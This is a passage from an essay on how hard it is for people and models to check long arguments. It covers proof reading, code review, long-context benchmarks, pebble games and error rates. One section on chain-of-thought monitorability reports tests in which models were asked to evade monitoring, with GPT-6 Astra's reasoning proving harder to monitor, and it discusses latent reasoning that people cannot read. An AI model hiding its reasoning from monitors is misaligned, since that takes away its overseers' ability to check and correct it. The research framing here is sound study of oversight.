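International masters did about as well when the familiar win was available as Class A players did when it wasn't. The distraction lowered the masters' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points, and a player that much stronger than an opponent almost never loses. But the best players were the least affected, so more expertise seems to reduce the problem.

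In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić and colleagues then recorded where another group of candidate masters looked. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found.

The eye movements are a reason for caution about second readings, although the people in these experiments were looking for a quicker win, not for errors in someone else's reasoning. A reviewer who has recognised a standard argument may sincerely believe they have reread it with an open mind, when they have mostly looked again at the parts that fit.

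### How mathematicians read a proof

Research on whole arguments comes mainly from mathematics education. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud as they judged up to eight arguments about whole numbers. Weber presented four short arguments as students' work. The other four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and Weber presented them as journal submissions. All eight mathematicians did research, but none specialised in number theory.

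Seven of the mathematicians first identified the type of proof, mainly from its assumptions, and then checked each line. This caught some faults immediately. One student tried to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, but the second line of the argument defined n as a multiple of 3. A mathematician rejected it at that line for assuming the conclusion. Checking the assumptions is part of a global check, and here it took a few seconds.

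Even when reading line by line, the mathematicians often reasoned informally. Between them, they considered 225 statements that someone could reasonably dispute. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, could not decide about six, and accepted the other 77 after some thought. Of those 77, they checked 15 with a small proof of their own, 33 with an informal explanation of why the statement should hold, and 19 with examples. The other ten fitted no category.

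In one of these examples, a mathematician was checking a formula that adds up the divisors of a number n in pairs. He tried n = 8, whose divisors are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that the formula worked. He then saw that this was because one number in each pair is below the square root of n and the other is above it. The formula fails for perfect squares, such as 9, because 3 is its own partner. The proof had already ruled out perfect squares, so he was right to accept the formula, but testing 8 could not have shown him that this condition was necessary.

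The 122 instant approvals are harder to interpret because the mathematicians gave no reasons aloud. Some of the statements were no doubt trivial, and others may have matched something the mathematician knew well. An error inside a familiar chunk would also be most likely to go unnoticed in these approvals.

Lack of expertise limited the mathematicians more obviously than memory did. One of the advanced arguments had appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, but four of the eight mathematicians could not tell whether one of its statements was justified. Three of them declined to give a verdict and the fourth called the proof "probably valid". Students have much more trouble. In an earlier study by Annie and John Selden, which Weber describes, eight undergraduates at first judged the four short arguments no better than chance. They improved when the interviewers asked them to reflect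 on what they had read, so their difficulty came partly from how they read, not only from how much mathematics they knew.

Eye-tracking gives some idea of how experts check proofs differently from novices. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short arguments. The two groups took about the same time overall. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the students did not. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic.

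The mathematicians also looked back and forth more often between consecutive lines. Alcock writes on the Oxford University Press blog that they did this particularly where the author had left a justification unstated. Researchers who study how people read proofs call the principle that justifies moving from one line to the next a warrant. Proofs often omit warrants, as step 6 of the argument about primes did with a fact about even numbers. A reader has to notice the gap, work out what is missing, and decide whether it is true. Eye movements can't show which of these a reader is doing, but the extra looking back suggests that mathematicians put more effort into the task than students do.

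### Do experts skim first?

Several of Weber's mathematicians said they read quickly through a proof for the general idea before going back for the details. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine more and described two strategies. A reader can zoom in on how each line follows from the last, or zoom out to see how the larger parts fit together.

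Inglis and Alcock looked for signs that readers skim a proof before checking it. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their total reading time, and the students after 66%. The figures were almost the same for a proof by contradiction with two separate cases, where an overview should have been especially useful. They concluded that the mathematicians had checked line by line from the start, and faster than the students.

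The average could hide some skimming, since it would still be 50% if half the readings began with a skim that reached the last line 10% of the way through and the rest reached it 90% of the way through. Inglis and Alcock also acknowledged that their proofs may have been too short to need an overview, and that the people Weber interviewed may have been describing how they read to understand a proof rather than to check it.

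Later studies weakened both explanations. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded people reading after being told either to check a proof or to understand it, and found negligible differences in how they read. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, studied the reading of complete research papers and the proofs inside them, and again found no evidence of skimming.

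Much of the conflict disappears if readers can find a proof's structure without skimming it. One of Weber's mathematicians read an opening line that assumed n² was odd, guessed that the author was splitting the proof into cases, and looked down the page to confirm that the even case was there. Someone who makes quick, specific checks like this could truthfully say that they check the structure first, even though their eyes spend nearly all their time moving from line to line. If so, experts rely on authors to announce the structure early and stick to it. Proofs are normally written this way, but a model's reasoning trace often isn't, since it may try several approaches and abandon them.

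### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid, even when it is only five lines long. One of the student arguments in Weber's study went from "n × n is a multiple of 3" directly to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is valid because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. It would not work for 4, since 6 × 6 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. All eight mathematicians saw which theorem the student needed, but they could not tell whether a student on that course was allowed to use it without stating it. Five eventually rejected the proof, all with reservations.

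Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians split six to six over an argument in calculus. One was uneasy about a line that appealed to "the properties of e", because it could hide a great many assumptions. Another could not tell which definitions the author had started from. Inglis and Alcock considered two reasons for such splits. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others noticed, in which case a short conversation should lead them to agree. Or they may have had different standards for how much an author can leave out.

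A larger study suggests that mathematicians disagree about proofs because their standards differ. In 2013 Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 mathematicians to judge one short calculus argument. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most did not change their minds, so they had not simply missed the problem.

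This is easy to overstate, because some researchers choose arguments they expect to be controversial. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments of different types. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that was only a picture. More than 98% agreed on the other three, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples. The mathematicians also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the picture and the computer-based proof.

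Disagreement between two experts is therefore weak evidence that either has missed an error. Both need to be told what they may take for granted before their verdicts are compared. This matters more when the author is a language model, because a mathematician reading a colleague's paper usually knows what people in that field regard as standard, but has much less idea of what a model has skipped and why.

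### Reviewing code

Software developers check one another's work by code review, in which a developer reads the lines a colleague has added or changed before they become part of the program. Some defects are visible in a single line, but others depend on several lines that may be far apart. For example, a change might make one file report distances in kilometres instead of miles, while another file, several hundred lines further on, still compares those distances with a limit in miles. Each line looks reasonable on its own, so the reviewer will only find the defect by connecting them.

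Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested whether working memory affects how well people review code. They measured the working-memory capacity of fifty people, most of them professional developers, and had them review three changes to an open-source program, one small and two larger, that contained planted defects. People with a higher capacity tended to find more of the defects that were spread across a change, although the association was moderate and other factors influenced it. There was almost no association for other defects.

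The difference between the types of defect suggests that memory itself helps reviewers find defects that involve distant lines, even when they can scroll back. They still have to remember what the earlier line did long enough to recognise that a later one conflicts with it, or at least to know that it is worth looking up. If people with better memories were simply better developers, they should have found more defects of every type. But a study of this kind can't prove that memory is the cause, and some other ability that goes with a good memory might explain part of the result.

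The reviewers also found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. Baum and colleagues expected the order of the parts to matter too, because a reviewer who sees related lines together has less to remember, but their results were too uncertain to show whether it did. The participants read code that people had written, and a language model may make different mistakes. But whether a person or a model wrote the code, a reviewer would still have to connect the two distant lines to catch the mix-up between miles and kilometres.

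## How much of a long context models use

A language model reviewing the same code change would have both files in its context window, so it wouldn't need to scroll back to see that one line uses kilometres and the other miles. It might still fail to connect the two lines, because a line can be in the window without affecting the answer.

### How a model looks back

Most language models are transformers, which look back at earlier text through a mechanism called attention. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in dozens of successive layers. In each layer, the newest token has a query, roughly a description of the information to look for. Every earlier token has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which is the information that token can pass on. A key that matches the query well gets a high score. The model converts the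 scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the values together in proportion to their weights. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the weight of token i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The model has access to every earlier token, but the weights it gives them must add up to a fixed total. If one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To get back to 96% among a million, it would need a score of about 17. Real models run many of these calculations side by side, and training can raise the scores of relevant tokens, so the loss needn't be this bad. But a developer who makes the window ten times longer can't assume that the model will use the extra text as well as it used the rest.

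A statement about a model's memory can therefore refer to three quantities. The first is the size of the window, which developers choose and publish. The second is how much of the text affects the answer. This varies with the task, and researchers estimate it by adding text or moving the relevant passage. The third is the number of facts a model can combine in one step, which is the closest equivalent to the human limit of about four. It is the hardest to measure because a model, like a person, may split the problem into parts.

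Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 a memory test that psychologists use on people. They showed it sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, and asked whether each matched the letter one, two or three places back. The model's performance fell steeply as the distance grew, and by their criterion its capacity was about three, much like a person's. Every letter stayed in the context window and the sequence took up very little of it, so a bigger window would not have helped.

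That test may make models look worse than they are. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on a wider set of tasks. On the three-back task, the models got between 67% and 85% right, against roughly 75% for people. They could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. They also did far better than people at remembering items while judging sums or sentences in between. When the models had to repeat 15 digits backwards, the best succeeded 83% of the time and the worst never did, while people manage about five digits. The models' advantage over people was therefore smaller when they had to change what they had stored than when they only had to copy it. All six models are old and small by the standards of late 2026.

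### Finding a passage

In the simplest long-context tests, a model has to find one fact in a long text. Liu, Lin, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and up to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than with no documents. Hsieh, Sun, Kriman and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *RULER*, which added tasks such as following a chain of variables and finding the most common words. All the models were advertised with windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

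Windows have since grown to about a million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that size in February 2024, according to the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the leading models of November 2026 have windows of about the same size. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can fill 922,000. Claude Fable 5.2 has a million-token window, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and so does Gemini 4 Neon, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

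Models have become much better at finding things in a window of that size. A harder retrieval test, MRCR, uses a long invented conversation in which the user makes many requests, including the same one eight times, such as for a poem about tapirs. The model must reproduce a specified one of the eight replies, such as the third poem, and is scored on how closely its answer matches the original. The table gives scores on texts of 512,000 to about a million tokens. The first three come from CodingFleet, a software vendor, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra.

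| Model | Score, 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

All five models came out in 2026 with windows of about a million tokens, so the size of a model's window is a poor guide to how well the model can search it. Newer models aren't always better at this either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, more than twice its successor's score. GPT-6 Astra made no errors between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and the complaint that models miss information in the middle of a long context is out of date for this kind of retrieval.

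MRCR is easier because its questions share words with the text. A model can find a poem about tapirs by searching for "tapirs". *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) removes this help. For example, the text might include a sentence about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. To recognise the sentence as relevant, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99% of such questions correctly on short texts and 70% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

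Reasoning often needs this second kind of retrieval. A step in a proof may depend on a condition stated 50 pages earlier in different words or notation, and the step contains no clue about what the model should search for. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors have probably improved at this kind of retrieval too, but a high MRCR score isn't enough to show it.

### Using the whole text

Some questions require a model to combine information from across a long text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa, Mitamura and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such questions. In one part, models get long lists of short texts and have to classify every item and then count to answer questions such as which category is the most common. Another part uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about what happened over a whole session. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini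 2.5 Pro all scored below 50%.

A model could fail at this because it overlooks some of the items or can't combine them. Du, Tian, Ronanki and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They padded ordinary problems in mathematics, question answering and programming with irrelevant text, and confirmed that the models could still recite the relevant parts. But the models solved fewer problems as the input got longer, with losses of 14% to 85%. Performance also fell when the padding was blank space.

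Du and colleagues then blocked attention to the padding so that it could not take weight away from the relevant tokens. Performance still fell, so the dilution in the example with scores of 10 and 0 can't be the whole explanation. It helped somewhat to have the model copy out the relevant facts before solving the problem, which turns a long problem back into a short one. People do the same thing when they collect the premises of a step on a fresh sheet of paper.

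*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of which problems are hard for transformers. A transformer processes each token without seeing the later ones, so if the input is cut in two, it has to process the first part before it knows what the second contains. To answer a question about both parts, it can use a limited summary of the first and look back at a limited number of its tokens. Schnabel and colleagues call a problem easy if fixed limits on the summary's size and the number of tokens are enough however long the input gets, and hard if those limits have to grow.

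Looking up a phone number is easy in this sense, while working out whether a chain of flights connects two cities is hard, because any flight in the first half of the list might matter once the model reads the second half. Schnabel and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which did well on the easy problems and failed on hard ones even when the inputs were fairly short. They also proved that a model can turn any hard problem into a series of easy ones by writing down intermediate steps.

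If the theory is right, a model that solves a hard problem in writing would do it in steps that each draw on a limited amount of earlier text. That would make the worry about a step with fifty premises less serious. But the theory describes a simplified transformer, and "limited" only means that the amount doesn't grow with the length of the text, so it could still be well above four.

More recent models score higher but show the same gap between finding information and combining it. The GraphWalks test fills the context window with a list of links between randomly named points. One version asks which points link directly to a given point, so the model can find each part of the answer in a single line. Another asks which points are a certain number of links away, so the model has to follow a chain of links from line to line. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, gives results for Claude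 Mythos 5 from Anthropic's documentation. At a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links and 79.4 on chains. Its score on chains was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, scored 83.3 on direct links and 68.1 on chains at a million tokens.

No person could follow those chains through a million tokens from memory, so Mythos 5 is far ahead of people at this. It is less clear whether it combines many facts at once to do so. A model that follows the links one at a time only has to keep track of its current place in the chain and what it has already found, and it can write both down.

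Claims that depend on a whole text, like the answers in these tests, are awkward to check. Suppose a model writes that nothing else in a program calls a certain function. That sentence is easy to remember, but checking it means covering the entire program, not just one or two earlier lines. A reader can search the files or read them a part at a time, so the obstacle is time rather than memory. A model that is weak at Oolong's questions may well get such a claim wrong.

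### Exact steps

Long reasoning can also go wrong when every fact is nearby. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied puzzles in which the solver rearranges a set of items into a target order using a few permitted moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. An ordinary program solves them in under a tenth of a second, but models working in text did worse as the minimum number of moves grew. Across twelve models, accuracy fell to one half somewhere between 19 and 31 moves.

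A constant chance of error at each step would produce some decline by itself. Guo and colleagues argue that the chance also rises along the way, and they describe it with the formula

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, d is the number of steps so far, and γ/L sets how fast the rate rises. For GPT-4o the rate starts at about 2% and goes up by a tenth of a percentage point with each step. The table compares this with a constant rate of 2.5%, which gives about the same accuracy at ten steps.

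| Steps | GPT-4o | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| 30 | 34% | 47% | 34% |
| 50 | under 10% | 28% | 10% |

The rising rate fits much better, but Guo and colleagues chose its values to fit this curve, so the match is not independent support. They also set L, the number of steps over which a model can still use its own earlier results, at 150, which is tiny compared with a window of over 100,000 tokens. They assumed this figure and did not measure it.

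The difficulty of finding the moves, as well as keeping track of them, could also explain part of the decline, since the number of possible routes grows quickly with the length of the solution. To test tracking separately, Guo and colleagues compared the arrangements written in a model's output with those its moves would actually have produced. The two overlapped less as the puzzles got longer, so the models were losing track of the position even though they wrote it down at every step.

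Telling the models to reason for longer and training them on solutions of the best length each raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Letting them hand the work to a program raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which a single error ruins the result, and they don't expect the same decline in summaries or short arithmetic problems. Their models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long overtaken, so the figure of 19 to 31 moves is unlikely to hold today.

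A person checking such a trace would find its errors unusually easy to spot, because each line follows from the one before by a single move and the checker needs very little memory to see that an item is in the wrong place. However, the trace may have a great many lines. When the model uses a program instead, the checker has to read the program but can largely ignore the intermediate positions.

### Beyond one window

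An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a long task, often produces more text than its context window can hold. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarises its work when the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. OpenAI says each compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, its programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and does better work when it uses its own notes.

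An agent can also divide the work among subagents, which are copies of the model with their own context windows and instructions. A subagent might read twenty papers and send back a paragraph. The main agent then reasons from that paragraph without having seen the papers.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a run that shows how large such work can get. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The hypothesis states that the zeros of the zeta function that determine how prime numbers are distributed all lie on one line. Claude did not prove this, but it proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the best earlier result of 41.6%.

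Claude produced 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words, over two sessions. That would fill a million-token context window 31 times, so no single copy of the model ever had all the work in context at once. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, which took a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks, and reviewed one another's proofs. Some searched for counterexamples, and others tried to prove the result again from scratch.

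The resulting argument is much smaller than the search. By Anthropic's account, Claude combined two recent lines of work on the zeros with a paper from 2000 to build a single mathematical object, and the decisive step was an inequality about that object. Two of the company's mathematicians studied Claude's paper and condensed the proof into a short note for experts. They could check the proof without reading the 650 failed ideas. At least in mathematics, then, the number of tokens in a run is a poor guide to how hard its result is to check.

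Other kinds of work are harder to check without their history. If an agent recommends a supplier after reading thousands of documents, the recommendation may rest on a line in a summary whose source was in an earlier context window. Someone reading only the final window would see the line but not its source. If the earlier windows are searchable, that person or another model can find where the line came from.

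### Text as the model's working memory

Long reasoning passes through written text partly because of how transformers work. Each token goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence before it has to write something. Results computed at one token can be used at later tokens, but only in higher layers. For example, a result from layer 40 is available to later tokens from layer 41 onwards. No layer follows the last one, so the model has to write a result from that layer as a token, which it can then process starting from the first layer.

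Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If a task needs a longer sequence of dependent operations than the model's layers allow, some intermediate results must pass through the reasoning trace, where people can read them. They argue that for hard enough tasks, the trace serves as the model's working memory. On this view, even a model with a million-token window has to do much of its long reasoning in readable tokens that each carry little information. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, about as much as five decimal digits.

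The argument applies only to work that has to happen in sequence. A model can add up many numbers in a few layers without writing anything, by adding pairs at the same time, then pairs of the totals, and so on. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text is complete or means what it appears to mean. Checking that requires experiments on the traces.

It also leaves open how hard a task has to be before the model needs to write out its reasoning. A more capable model may do in one pass what an older one had to spell out. In tests that involved explicitly asking the models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks, and partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding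 the reasoning it needed, as Korbak and colleagues would expect. But fewer steps also make an honest model's reasoning harder to follow, because each step covers more of the problem.

Developers could also build models that don't need to reason in text. In hidden-state reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the model skips choosing a word and feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input. That list holds far more than 17 bits, and people can't read it. Some theoretical work suggests that such models could explore several lines of reasoning at once.

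Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined two methods of this kind, Coconut and CODI, each with six hidden steps. They first cut the hidden reasoning short to see whether the models needed it. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no hidden steps. Earlier researchers had taken good results on these puzzles as evidence of a hidden parallel search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could use written steps, use hidden steps or answer immediately. They found almost no difference between using hidden steps and answering immediately, so the earlier gains had probably come from the training.

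The models did need their hidden steps for arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spends on three crosswords and eight sudokus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden state into the ten words or numbers it most resembled. For this problem, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the same order as in a written solution. Depending on the model, the researchers found a complete expected solution this way for 65% to 93% of the correct answers.

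Finding the right numbers among ten candidates doesn't prove that the model used them, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried a method that needs no expected solution. It proposes a step that a hidden state might represent, changes the question, and checks whether the hidden state changes as it should if it represents that step. They could confirm a full line of reasoning for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. A reader looking for the mistake behind a wrong answer would therefore often find no reasoning they could read, though that is itself a reason to distrust the answer.

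These results are encouraging mainly for models like the ones in the study. The larger model had about a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, and the arithmetic took at most eight steps. Both methods also train the model on written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them with hidden ones, one at a time, so it is not surprising that the hidden steps resemble the written ones. A large model that learned to reason in hidden states only by being rewarded for correct answers would be under much less pressure from training to use steps that a person would recognise.

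So far, developers have had little to gain from using the method in place of readable text. On the arithmetic problems, the billion-parameter model got 59% right when it wrote out its steps, 56% with CODI and 36% with Coconut.

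## What it costs to check a long argument

Even readable reasoning takes memory and time to check. We can estimate how much by drawing the argument as a graph, with a node for each statement and an arrow from each premise to the statement that depends on it. The ten-step argument about primes has ten nodes and ten arrows. No arrows lead into statements 1, 4 and 7, the starting premises, and every chain of arrows ends at statement 10. No chain returns to where it began, which would make the argument circular.

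### The pebble game

Computer scientists devised the pebble game to study how much memory a program needs. It also gives a measure of how many statements a person would have to hold at once to check an argument in their head. A pebble on a node means that the person currently has that statement in mind. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant (1977), in *On Time Versus Space*, give three rules:

1. The player can put a pebble on a starting premise at any time.
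2. The player can put a pebble on any other statement if all its premises have pebbles.
3. The player can remove a pebble at any time.

The aim is to get a pebble onto the conclusion while having as few as possible on the graph at once.

A player who works through the argument about primes in its printed order needs five pebbles, four for the statements to keep in mind at step 8 and one for statement 8. Only the last step uses statement 4, so the player can save a pebble by leaving statement 4 until just before that step.

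Starting with the multiples of 3 saves another pebble. The player goes from statement 1 to 3, combines 3 with 7 to reach 8, and forgets everything except 8. They then bring back statement 1, work through 2, 5 and 6, combine 6 with 8, and finish with 4. This takes three pebbles, the minimum for any argument with a two-premise step, but the player has to visit statement 1 twice.

### A million premises

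An argument might start from 1,048,576 premises. The first round of steps combines them in pairs, the next round combines the results in pairs, and so on, until one conclusion remains after 20 rounds. Computer scientists call this shape a binary tree. The argument has more than a million steps, but the player needs only 22 pebbles.

A tree with one round has two premises and a conclusion, so it takes three pebbles. With two rounds, the player works out one half with three pebbles, leaves one on the result, and uses three pebbles for the other half, for a total of four. Each further round doubles the number of premises but adds only one pebble, so a tree with h rounds takes h + 2 pebbles.

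No strategy can succeed with fewer than 22 pebbles on the board at once. A path from a starting premise to the conclusion is open if it has no pebbles on it. All the paths are open at the start and none are at the end, so there is a last move that closes the only open paths left, and no path opens again after it. This move must put a pebble on a starting premise, because any other statement can take a pebble only when its premises already have them, and then every path through it is already closed. The path from that starting premise to the conclusion meets 20 other branches, and each must contain at least one pebble, or a path through it would still be open. With the pebble just placed, that makes at least 21. If there are exactly 21, removing any of them would reopen a path, which can't happen after this move, so the player's next move has to add a 22nd.

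Nordström's *New Wine into Old Wineskins* (2015) gives the same formula and shows that the player needs exactly one fewer pebble if they can slide a pebble from a premise to the conclusion, as a person might replace one thought with the next.

Nobody can keep 22 statements in working memory. Someone who can hold four could check a tree with only four starting premises, and someone who can hold seven could check one with 32. But a checker who can look statements up needs to hold only three at a time, a step's two premises and its conclusion, which is within the limit of about four that Halford and colleagues proposed. They would still have more than a million steps to check, which at a minute each would take almost nine years of full-time work.

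### Results that many steps use

Each statement in a tree is used only once, so the player can then forget it. In other arguments, dozens of steps may depend on the same result, and the player has to remember it or derive it again. Hopcroft and colleagues proved that if each step has a fixed limit on its number of premises, any argument with n statements needs at most n/log n pebbles, up to a constant factor. Trees need only about log n. For a million statements, with base-2 logarithms, the formulas give about 50,000 and 20. The const factors would change both figures, but the gap would still grow with n.

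Nordström reports that Paul, Tarjan and Celoni proved that some arguments need about n/log n pebbles, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor. Using that few pebbles can also take exponentially many moves, because the player has to keep rederiving forgotten results. *On Time Versus Space* says the strategy "may be rather time consuming".

*Time-space trade-offs in a pebble game* describes an extreme case in which a player with enough pebbles, some multiple of √n, can finish an argument of n statements in n moves. With a smaller multiple of √n, the player can still finish, but needs at least 2^(c√n) moves, where c is a constant. If c were 0.1, an argument with a million statements would then take at least 2^100 moves, a number with 31 digits.

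Researchers designed these graphs to be difficult, and an ordinary proof is unlikely to look like one. But they show that no general method can check long arguments in a reasonable amount of time while keeping only a few statements in memory. An AI agent that compacts its context faces a mild form of the same trade-off, since it may have to rederive any result that its summary left out.

### Pebbles in actual proofs

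*Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) applies a version of the game to 47,248 proofs written for Metamath, a proof assistant (software that checks every inference in a formal proof). In this version, a premise loses its pebble to make room for the conclusion of the last step that uses it, so a step with two premises counts as two statements instead of three. The median proof had 15 statements and needed five pebbles.

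That is only slightly above Cowan's estimate of four chunks, but the proofs are short because each can cite earlier theorems as single steps. A reader who doesn't know those theorems would have to look them up.

Lindsay and colleagues also added up the number of pebbles on the graph after every step, because an audience may get tired if even a small board is always full. Metamath stores proofs in an order that suits the software. Its proof that there are infinitely many primes begins with a statement that no step uses until step 48. Lindsay and colleagues reordered the proof and moved this statement to step 47. The peak fell from nine pebbles to six and the total from 224 to 137, with no change in length. Across the library, their best methods reduced the total by an average of about 14% for trees and 25% for other proofs. The two measures sometimes conflict, as in one proof where the total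 fell from 31 to 27 but the peak rose from three to four.

They did not test whether people find the reordered proofs easier. The game also assumes that someone has already decided when to drop each statement, as a lecturer does for an audience. A person reading an unfamiliar argument doesn't know which statements will matter later, so they will probably try to keep too many or drop the wrong ones.

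### Reading time

Written records solve the memory problem only if the reader has time to read them. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take about 52 hours to read once. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the time would range from about 42 to 71 hours. The 31 million tokens that Claude produced while working on the Riemann hypothesis would take about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

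People presumably read more slowly when checking, though it is hard to say by how much. Carver, an earlier reading researcher, thought that readers change speed with their purpose, and put the rate at 200 words a minute for learning a text and 138 for memorising it. Brysbaert found no evidence for such changes, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. At 138 words a minute, a million tokens would take about 91 hours. None of these rates includes time to judge whether one line follows from another, so 52 hours is a minimum for an average reader who skips nothing.

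### False alarms and missed errors

A longer argument also gives its author more chances to make a mistake. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that if each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. With 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one error is over 99%.

Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose an argument has 5,000 sound steps and the checker wrongly objects to 1% of them. That produces 50 false alarms on average, and if each takes 15 minutes to settle, they add more than 12 hours of work. If the argument also contains one real error, which the checker has an 80% chance of noticing, fewer than one in 50 of the checker's objections will be correct. Whoever reviews the objections may then start to dismiss them too quickly.

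A second checker could review the objections and keep only those they agree with. If the second checker has the same error rates and the two make mistakes independently, they will agree on a false alarm only about once in every two arguments of this length. But they will both recognise the real error only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the extra review raises the chance that the error survives from 20% to 36%.

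When an argument contains several errors, a checker can be good at finding each one and still be likely to miss something. Suppose there are m errors and the checker catches each with probability p. Suppose also that the catches are independent, so that catching or missing one error doesn't change the chance of catching another. The chance of catching two particular errors is then p × p, and the chance of catching all m is p^m. The chance of missing at least one is therefore

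1 − p^m

| Errors in the argument | Checker catches 90% of errors | Checker catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

A reader's chances of catching different errors are seldom independent. A reader who misunderstands a definition may miss every error that involves it. In the most extreme case, a reader with a 90% chance of catching each of five errors either catches them all or misses them all. The chance of missing at least one is then 10%, compared with 41% if the chances were independent, but the chance of missing all five rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

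A second reader helps less when both readers miss the same errors. If two readers each miss 10% of errors, both will miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones. Readers with similar training are at particular risk because the same familiar pattern may distract them all, as the smothered mate distracted many of the chess players.

Authors can make a conclusion more reliable by giving two independent arguments for it. By Viteri and DeDeo's formula, a single chain of 200 steps fails 18% of the time if there is one error per thousand steps. Two independent arguments of 100 steps each would both fail only 0.9% of the time, for the same amount of reading.

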